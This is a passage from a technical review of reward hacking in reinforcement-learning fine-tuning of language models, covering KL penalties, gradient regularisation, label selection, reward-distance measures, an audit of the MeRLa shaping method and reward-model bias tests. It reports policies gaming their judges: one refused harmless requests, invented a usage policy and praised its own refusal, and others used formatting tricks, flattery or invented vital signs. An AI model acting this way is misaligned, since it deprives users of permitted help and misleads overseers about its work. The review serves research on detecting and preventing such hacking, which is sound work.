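*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in the reference policy. The pretrained language model used as this policy only predicts human behaviour, though developers hope it represents what trusted people would do. In unfamiliar situations, a sensible predictor spreads probability over many possible actions, including some that no trusted person would take.

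If the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action that people never take, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the predictor. Its divergence from people's real behaviour would be infinite. The penalty is therefore weakest where the predictor is most uncertain.

Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory to prove that a KL constraint does not reliably control an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice, though they considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the exact failure. They suggest replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about whether a trusted person would take an action counts against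 the action.

### Conflicting evidence from training

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the usual test of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one reward model as the gold standard, used it to label training data for other reward models, and then trained policies to maximise reward from those models. The policies' reward kept rising, but their gold scores eventually fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score in these experiments, according to the account in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

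Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce that decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were most likely not independent of quality, so that the features that raised the reward made the answers worse. They also acknowledge that those reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores. They then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, but the gold judge gave all of them low scores by the end of training. A larger judge raised the peak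 gold score and delayed its decline but did not prevent the hacking.

To test the KL penalty, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. They tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge in a similar way at every setting.

Policies trained on judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from the gold judge, but the Llama policy did so by deceiving both judges. It refused harmless requests, invented a usage policy that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected, even though the judges had instructions to look for manipulation. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the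 time.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that led to the deceptive policy scored 85.9. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which was not trained on the gold judge's reasoning, scored 85.1, and its policies hacked it in the usual way.

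A strong penalty can also lower accuracy. In multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues, where the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, a model trained without a penalty was right 97.8% of the time. With β = 0.3, accuracy was only 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the accepted answers back towards their proportions in the reference model, where about 13% were wrong. Those proportions alone would limit accuracy to about 87%. The rest of the loss came from answers that the checker rejected but the model kept giving because of the penalty.

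Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach. They also compared two ways to repair the checker that removed the same number of mistakes. Removing one wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing a different wrong answer from each problem led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The experiments used a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and planted mistakes, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

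The penalty helped in other experiments. In the PAR study, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the win rate. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of a KL penalty for each model size and compared it with no penalty and with gradient regularisation, which discourages sharp changes in reward. The chat results below are win rates against reference answers, and the mathematics results are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

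| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
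| Mathematics, answer check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty improved every result with a reward model or a language-model judge. With an answer check, it reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. This fits the result from Li and colleagues, since a penalty has a downside but prevents little when training on the reward already leads to correct answers.

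That does not explain why the penalty failed in the judge study, where the reward was easy to exploit. One likely reason is that it was too weak. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an answer by about 22,000 for each extra point of reward, and the judges' scores ranged over 9 points. Liu and colleagues also used the standard form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores. This weakens the penalty further when the scores are close together. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without the division, and the PAR runs used PPO.

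Training length probably matters too. A penalty that only slows the drift towards an exploit will look effective after one pass through the data, which is when the PAR study measured its win rates, but useless if training continues until every policy has learned the exploit. The penalty does more than delay exploitation, however, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped each chat run early and it still helped. None of these studies varied reward quality, effective penalty strength and training length separately, so this explanation remains untested.

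### Steering training away from sharp peaks

Unlike a KL penalty, gradient regularisation lets the policy move as far as it likes but steers it away from places where the reward changes abruptly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks, where a small change, such as strange formatting, greatly raises the score without improving the answer. Their objective is

E[R] − λ‖∇E[R]‖²

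The gradient ∇E[R] measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the model's weights change, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Near a peak with curvature k, the gradient at a distance d from the top is kd. At a distance of 0.1, the squared gradient is 0.01 for a gentle peak with k = 1 and 100 for a sharp one with k = 100. The penalty therefore makes a sharp peak much harder to approach.

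The theoretical argument links flat peaks to accurate rewards. On a flat peak, the policy seldom produces two similar answers with very different rewards. If similar answers have similar true values, every such pair reveals an error in the learned reward. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most a, but a fraction p of sampled pairs are similar answers whose learned rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than a. The pairwise loss then exceeds its lowest possible value by at least

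2p(σ(K) − σ(a))²

For a = 0.5, K = 3 and p = 10%, this is about 0.02. Measuring the loss on new answers during training requires new labels, but measuring the gradient does not.

To apply the penalty, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the same sampled answers for both calculations. In one experiment, applying the penalty this way increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

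Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every row of the table. Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter model fooled the mathematics judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The answer-check reward included a formatting bonus, which acts as a shaping term. The same model optimised for that bonus at the expense of correct answers. Gradient regularisation made its formatting slightly worse but its answers more accurate. In the chat experiments, GPT-4.1 nano labelled the preference data and judged the final answers, so those win rates would not reveal a flaw in its preferences.

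The proof assumes continuous actions and a meaningful distance between answers, but neither is straightforward for text. In reasoning tasks, a tiny edit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward may not be smooth. Gradient regularisation also does not protect against broad, consistent errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates flattery of every kind, flattering answers form a wide, flat region of high predicted reward, and gradient regularisation may even steer the policy there. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flat but incorrect peaks could cause hacking and make a low gradient falsely reassuring, although they did not see this in their experiments.

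### Reference resets as hidden regularisation

The same theory may explain why replacing the reference policy during training can work better than lowering β. The two methods are equivalent if training reaches the optimum before each replacement, but Ackermann and colleagues found a difference when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate reward model as the gold judge. The table shows how often the judge scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary.

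| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β worked as well as resets. After each reset, the gradient first grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's known tendency to drift towards flatter regions late in training. A developer who resets as soon as the reward stops rising would therefore miss much of the benefit.

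Resets worked less well in the chat experiments, where they beat an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest model but not for the two larger ones. They also need many more training steps than explicit gradient regularisation.

### Correcting the reward before training exploits it

None of these penalties corrects a mistaken reward. Human labels can, but only if they cover the answers that training would exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose those answers when expert labels are scarce. Its method, envelope sampling, gives extra weight to answers that would become common if the judge had underrated them.

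Let p be an answer's probability under the policy that is optimal for the current judge. If the judge's errors on any two answers differ by at most S, the answer's highest possible probability under a corrected reward is

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−S/β))

The method computes this number for every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. The full version also limits the variance of the judge's errors. In the earlier three-answer example, the exploit has probability 0.1% under the reference policy and 1.8% under the optimal policy at β = 0.5. With S = 2, its share of the envelope is 21%. If 20 answers were drawn from the envelope for labelling, the exploit would appear about four times on average, compared with 0.02 times under the reference policy.

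Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that explains this choice. If C is the largest factor by which any plausible optimal policy favours an answer relative to the labelled sample, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

(C / 2β) × variance of the remaining reward error

where both the shortfall and the best policy take the KL penalty into account. The envelope makes C as small as possible. The bound assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge are both within the chosen distance of the original judge, which developers usually cannot check.

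One experiment trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model revised the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose to 0.658. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and quality scores in place of physicians.

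Another experiment tested flattery directly. A model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and the optimal policy for the judge at β = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time. The optimal policy's error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but was 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope samples. Each question had only two possible answers, and Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimal policies exactly instead of training them, so the experiment tests the choice of labels but not the full training process.

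Reward repair, the method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that adds a learned correction to a handwritten reward, also gathers labels where the current reward makes the policy behave badly. It uses its reference policy only as a contrast in the comparisons, so a mediocre reference policy does not limit the final policy as it would under a KL penalty.

These comparisons may miss an error that neither policy reveals. To address this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a version that considers the set of all policies that could still be optimal given the preferences so far. If the usual two policies are too similar to be informative, it compares the two policies in that set that differ most. For small tasks in which the true return is a weighted sum of known features, they prove that the total reward lost during learning grows no faster, up to a constant factor, than with an earlier method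 that learns the whole reward from preferences. Finding the most informative pair is much harder for a large neural network because the set of possibly optimal policies is difficult to compute.

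## Combining the safeguards and checking that they held

MeRLa combines a conservation loss, a ranking-preservation loss and a KL penalty. The two losses push its shaping term in opposite directions, and the KL penalty is so weak that small errors in the shaping term can change the policy a lot. The published results do not show whether the safeguards worked. A developer can find out with a series of tests, the first of which need no policy training.

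### MeRLa's design

Chu starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and a reward model trained on a public preference dataset. The shaping network computes the score F from the prompt's representation, the answer's representation, and the difference between them. It has two layers with 256 hidden units. Chu says it has under 1 million parameters, but Llama 3 8B represents a text with 4,096 numbers, so with three such inputs the first layer alone would have about 3.1 million weights unless something compresses the inputs first.

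The representations come from a frozen copy of the reference model, so a given answer gets the same score throughout training. When Chu took the representations from the changing policy instead, the variance of the network's output over 1,000 steps rose from 0.002 to 0.087, and the final win rate fell from 90.8% to 87.1%. Freezing the encoder does not close the coverage gap, because the policy can still write answers unlike any the network learned from.

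The shaping network learns first, on 64 auxiliary tasks. For each task, the loss is

loss = ranking loss + 0.05 × entropy loss + 0.1 × conservation loss

The ranking loss is the usual pairwise loss on preferred and rejected answers. The entropy loss falls as the shaped rewards in a batch spread out, which discourages the network from giving everything the same score. This phase adds about 2 GPU-hours. Chu then freezes the network and trains the policy with GRPO on R + αF minus the KL penalty, using α = 0.3, β = 0.004 and eight answers per prompt.

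### How the safeguards interact

With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, an exactly conservative F has the same value for every answer to a prompt. The ranking loss depends on the difference between two such answers:

α[F(y⁺) − F(y⁻)] + R(y⁺) − R(y⁻) = R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)

The right-hand side contains nothing the network can adjust, so the ranking loss gives the network no training signal. The loss can change F only to the extent that F stops being conservative.

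MeRLa's weights determine where the two losses balance. Suppose the base reward ties two answers and F scores the preferred one d points higher. The nearest conservative score is the midpoint, so the conservation loss is d²/4 and the weighted sum is

−log σ(0.3d) + 0.1 × d²/4

This is lowest at d ≈ 2.1, where the conservation loss is about 1.1. Chu reports a final loss of 0.0034, about 300 times smaller. If the base reward already favoured the preferred answer, the ranking loss would pull less strongly, but the base reward would have to favour that answer by about 3.9 points to bring the conservation loss at the minimum down to 0.0034. Base rewards in Chu's held-out pairs have a standard deviation of only 0.8. Either the network learned almost nothing about which answers people prefer, or the fit left the terminal potentials free, in which case the conservation loss can be near zero for any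 scorer.

The training results support the second explanation. The conservative part of F is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it has no effect under GRPO. MeRLa still raised GRPO's win rate by 6.5 points, and all of that gain must come from the part of F that is not conservative. Chu argues that shaping cannot reduce performance because it preserves the optimal policy, but under GRPO, shaping with that guarantee could not improve performance either.

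Caps can also interfere with conservation. Suppose a potential rises by 0.5 in each of two steps and falls by 1 in a third, for a total of zero. If the code clips every shaping reward to between −0.5 and 0.5, the same three steps earn 0.5, and a policy that can repeat them can exploit the loop. Limiting the potential itself avoids this, because the differences still cancel.

### What a small residual does to the policy

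A loss of 0.0034 would not be negligible even if the terminal potentials had been fixed at zero, because it corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.058 (√0.0034). At the KL-penalised optimum, a difference ΔF between two answers' residuals multiplies the odds of one over the other by e^(αΔF/β), and α/β is 75 with MeRLa's settings.

| Difference in residuals | Change in log-odds | Factor on the odds |
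|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (Chu's figure) | 0.225 | 1.25 |
| 0.058 (one typical residual) | 4.4 | 79 |
| 0.117 (typical residuals in opposite directions) | 8.7 | about 6,300 |

The difference would have to stay under about 0.009 to keep the factor below 2. For two answers with equal and opposite residuals, that means a conservation loss of about 0.00002, or 1/160 of the reported loss. Raising β to 0.04 would also reduce the factor from 79 to about 1.5.

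These factors describe the optimum, which training may never reach. They must also be compared with the effect of the base reward, since at β = 0.004 a lead of 0.0175 in base reward offsets a residual difference of 0.058. The residual therefore matters mainly when the base reward scores answers almost equally, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards makes such near-ties matter more. A residual is small only relative to β/α, which is about 0.013 here, so a conservation loss reported without α and β is weak evidence of safety.

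### The reported results

Chu tested the trained models on four benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | MATH | IFEval |
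|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.0% | 7.12 | 34.2% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | 84.3% | 8.58 | 44.5% | 74.8% |
| DAPO | 86.9% | 8.81 | 47.8% | 77.3% |
| MeRLa with GRPO | 90.8% | 9.14 | 53.4% | 81.2% |

MeRLa also raised PPO's win rate from 78.6% to 85.2%. The gain was smaller when the base reward was better, at 4.2 points with a reward model that scores reasoning steps and 3.5 points with an ensemble of five reward models.

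The starting score of 61.0% is hard to reconcile with other measurements. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, which reproduces the public leaderboard, lists Llama 3 8B Instruct at 22.9%, and *AlphaDPO* (2024) gives it 24.0%. At 61.0%, this small model would have beaten GPT-4 Omni, which led the July 2024 leaderboard with 57.5%. Chu labels the row "Base", but the original model without chat training would presumably score lower than the Instruct version. Chu's scores for the other methods are also high. Chu reports 80.4% for DPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs, while *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports 41.84% for DPO on the same starting model.

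Chu names the standard judge and prompt template, so there is no obvious explanation. The differences between methods may still be meaningful if all the methods were scored by the same procedure, but the absolute scores can't be compared with anyone else's.

As evidence that MeRLa did not cause reward hacking, Chu reports that the trained policy's n-gram diversity (the variety of its short word sequences) rose by 23% and that GPT-4 rated the policy higher on every dimension, including increases of 4% for honesty and 9% for safety. Greater diversity makes it less likely that the policy collapsed into one repeated template. But a policy can produce flattery in varied wording, and DIVER's ungated runs showed that long, poor answers can score well on diversity.

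The GPT-4 scores are weak evidence too, because a policy can learn to get high scores from a judge without giving better answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a program that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt can score 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 9.55 on MT-Bench, where MeRLa scored 9.14. People designed that answer to fool the judge, but the policy that learned to praise its own refusals fooled GPT-4.1 without anyone designing its answers to do so.

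The gains on MATH and IFEval are better evidence, because whether an answer is right or an instruction was followed does not depend on a judge's taste. These gains make it unlikely that optimizing for reward reduced the real ability of MeRLa's policy, but they do not measure whether the policy became more flattering in open-ended conversation, where the shaping term and the judge have the most influence.

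### Testing loops and end states

The easiest tests need only the reward code. If an agent can revisit states, the developer compares the total discounted shaping reward along equally long routes between the same two states, including loops. If the totals differ, the shaping term is not conservative. The developer also checks that every terminal state has zero potential.

Text generation has no loops, so only the end states matter. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the shaping term and compares the spread of scores within each prompt to β/α. For MeRLa, score differences within a prompt much larger than 0.013 would noticeably change the optimal policy.

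This test would also resolve a puzzle in Chu's results. On 2,000 held-out pairs, shaping reduced the standard deviation of the reward from 0.80 to 0.35. If 0.35 is the standard deviation of R + 0.3F, then F must have a standard deviation of at least (0.80 − 0.35)/0.3 = 1.5 and must offset much of the variation in the base reward. This is harmless but useless to GRPO if F varies mainly between prompts, whereas if F varies within prompts, it overrides the base reward on a large scale.

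A shaping term can pass on every sampled loop and answer and still fail on one that the policy finds later. Terms meant to favour some answers, such as a diversity bonus, fail by design, so the developer needs to check instead that the cap or gate on them works.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

A reward distance compares the shaped reward with the base reward after removing the differences that harmless shaping can cause. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, which replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

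R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does the average reward that the formula subtracts, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

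A small EPIC distance limits the regret, which is the return lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. The bound is

regret ≤ 16K × (size of the reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

where K measures how well the sampled transitions cover those that the optimal policies make. Even with perfect coverage (K = 1), γ = 0.99 and a reward of size 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a regret of 160. Earning 1 at every step forever is worth only 100. The bound is useful only for very small distances.

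Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that EPIC can also report a difference between rewards that rank all policies identically. Their STARC distances, which include the one that Skalse and Abate used, avoid this by taking the task's real transitions into account. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the next state and V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Rescaling both rewards to the same size and measuring how far apart they are then gives the distance. It bounds the worst-case regret from both sides, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so a large distance always means that some pair of policies would be badly misranked.

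Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated tasks with 32 states. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. When they measured size and distance differently in the last steps of the calculation, the correlation for an EPIC-style distance fell to 0.052.

The STARC formula is simple for whole answers from a language model. V is the average reward of the answers to a prompt and is zero once an answer is finished, so the developer subtracts each reward's average for the prompt and compares the results. In the running example, the base rewards of 1.0 for the good answer and 0.8 for the flattering one become 0.1 and −0.1. The shaped rewards of 1.06 and 1.22 become −0.08 and 0.08. The correlation is −1, so the distance is 1, the maximum. With conservative shaping, the rewards of 0.85 and 0.65 also become 0.1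 and −0.1, so the distance is 0. Code that treats each finished answer as a state with its own removable potential would report a distance of 0 in both cases.

EPIC is less suitable for text. It samples states at random, so it evaluates rewards on jumps from one text to an unrelated one, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards are inaccurate on inputs so far from their training data.

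Sampling noise can make equivalent rewards look different. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and the same reward with random potential-based shaping, although the true distance was zero. The estimated distance was 1.38 to a random reward and 1.71 to the exact opposite of the original reward. The developer therefore needs a control, such as the base reward plus shaping from a potential known to be harmless, and should worry if adding the learned term produces a clearly larger distance from the base reward than the control does.

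A low distance from the base reward also does not show whether the base reward is right. An average over sampled answers can hide an exploit that almost never appears in the sample.

### Comparing the reward with people's rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward directly with human judgements, so it needs no true reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person which of two trajectories is better, or whether they are equally good, for a number of pairs. If the reward agrees with the person on P pairs and reverses Q pairs, the coefficient is

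(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X counts the pairs tied only by the reward and Y those tied only by the person. It ranges from −1 to 1. If the base reward agrees with a person on 17 of 20 pairs and reverses 3, it scores 0.7. If the shaped reward agrees on only 13 of the same pairs, it scores 0.3, and the shaping term has made the reward worse.

The pairs can also include gambles. In a driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so it has a higher expected reward than staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that gamble still ranks the three single outcomes as the reward does, so only the gamble shows that the penalty for crashing is too small.

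Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if both options in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. For a language model, this means comparing answers to the same prompt. Otherwise, harmless differences between prompts would look like errors.

In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it. The study used a small game, not language models. The coefficient also reflects the judges' tastes, so a reward that favours flattery will score well if the judges like being flattered. Rare errors barely lower the score, since one reversed pair in 1,000 still leaves it at 0.998.

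### Checking fresh answers during training

All these results can go out of date once training starts. Chu froze the shaping network before the policy began to change, so the network never learned from the trained policy's answers. A developer can check whether the results still hold by sampling new pairs from the current policy at regular intervals, having people or a reliable checker rank them, and counting how many pairs the shaped reward ranks in the opposite order. If accuracy falls on new pairs but stays steady on the original ones, the policy has moved to answers that the reward scores wrongly.

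The number of labels limits what this can detect. With 200 pairs, an exploit that appears in 1% of answers has a 98% chance of turning up at least once, but one that appears in 0.1% has only a 33% chance.

The developer should also plot the shaped reward, the base reward and the gold judge's score against the KL divergence from the reference policy. Two runs can move the policy very different distances in the same number of steps, and plotting against KL lets the developer compare them at equal distances.

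| Shaped reward | Base reward | Gold score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Falls | The policy exploits the shaping term |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Rises | The shaping term corrects an error in the base reward |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The policy exploits the base reward |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | No hacking, or a flaw that the gold judge shares |

Some exploits, such as a rare answer with an enormous reward, need little KL divergence. They appear as a sudden jump in reward while KL stays almost constant, so a smooth curve drawn between widely spaced checkpoints can hide them.

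Chu reports that MeRLa reached 90% of its final reward within 150 steps, compared with 250 for DAPO and more than 350 for PPO. If each reward curve shows the reward that its own run optimised, the curves are not comparable, and the reward would also rise quickly for a policy that had found an exploit.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

Retraining without a safeguard tests whether it made a difference. If the conservation loss was preventing hacking, removing it should raise the shaped reward and lower the gold score. If neither changes, either the loss prevented no hacking in that run or another safeguard prevented the same hacking without it.

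Chu removed parts of MeRLa one at a time. Performance dropped by about 3.7% without the ranking loss, 3.2% without the conservation loss, 2.6% without the entropy loss and 5.5% without the component that selects training tasks. All four parts therefore seem useful, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit comes from preventing exploitation and how much from helping the network learn. When explaining the result for the conservation loss, Chu describes it as a diversity regulariser, which is not its role in the theory. Chu did not remove the KL penalty in any of these runs.

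Removing one safeguard at a time also misses overlap between them. A cap and a KL penalty can both keep a rare exploit from spreading, so removing either one alone may change nothing while removing both causes a collapse. Testing every combination of three safeguards takes eight settings, each with several random seeds. Short runs can also mislead, because a policy may need more time to find the exploit that the removed safeguard was blocking.

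### Taking the learned reward apart

A trained policy's behaviour also gives evidence of what its reward favoured. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the reward from behaviour alone. They show a network one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train it to pick out the trained model's answer. At the KL-penalised optimum, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities equals the reward R divided by the penalty weight β, plus a constant for each prompt, so the network's score approximates the reward up to scale.

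Next, they split the score into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state as a sum of a few learned patterns. The reward is then the sum of the features' contributions. They average each feature's contribution over 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, and flag the feature if it raises the reward and this average is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution.

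The reconstructed rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with five known rewards. For a reward that favoured long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which covered verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The flagged part of the reward scored a hacked answer above a clean one in 86% to 91% of random pairs, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward.

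Beigi and colleagues then retrained the model with the flagged part as a penalty. In their synthetic test, this cut the gap between the training reward and the gold reward from 1.86 to 0.41. A KL penalty with β = 0.02 cut it only to 1.42. In a separate test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

To audit a shaping term in this way, the developer would decompose two runs, one with the term and one without. Features that appear only in the shaped run, and that reward padding or flattery, suggest that the shaping term is the cause. But the method requires examples of the kind of hacking to be detected, so it can miss new kinds. It also detects only what the policy has already learned to do.

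### Testing for known biases

Reward models share several biases that a developer can test for directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard, and found these biases in all five:

- **Length.** An older model preferred wordy answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones had overcorrected, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.
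- **Overconfidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Flattery.** When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred to agree in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they otherwise scored the right answer highest.
- **Position.** Changing the order of multiple-choice options shifted accuracy by 2 to 28%.
- **Style.** Rewards correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

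Some of these biases have a cheap repair. Fein and colleagues average the reward model's internal representations of, say, wordy answers and concise ones, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then remove that direction from every representation h:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

Despite its name, mechanistic reward shaping edits the reward model instead of adding a term to the reward. It reduced the length and overconfidence biases in all five models, and position bias in three. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for flattery, because agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong lie along the same direction in the model, and removing that direction weakened both.

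Running the same tests on the base reward and the shaped reward shows where a bias comes from. If the base reward scores the flattering answer higher in 30% of cases and the shaped reward does so in 45%, the shaping term has increased the bias. If both do so in 30% of cases, the bias comes from the base reward. These tests cover only biases that someone has already described, mostly on questions with a checkable answer. Fein and colleagues also did not measure how much policies pick up these biases during training.
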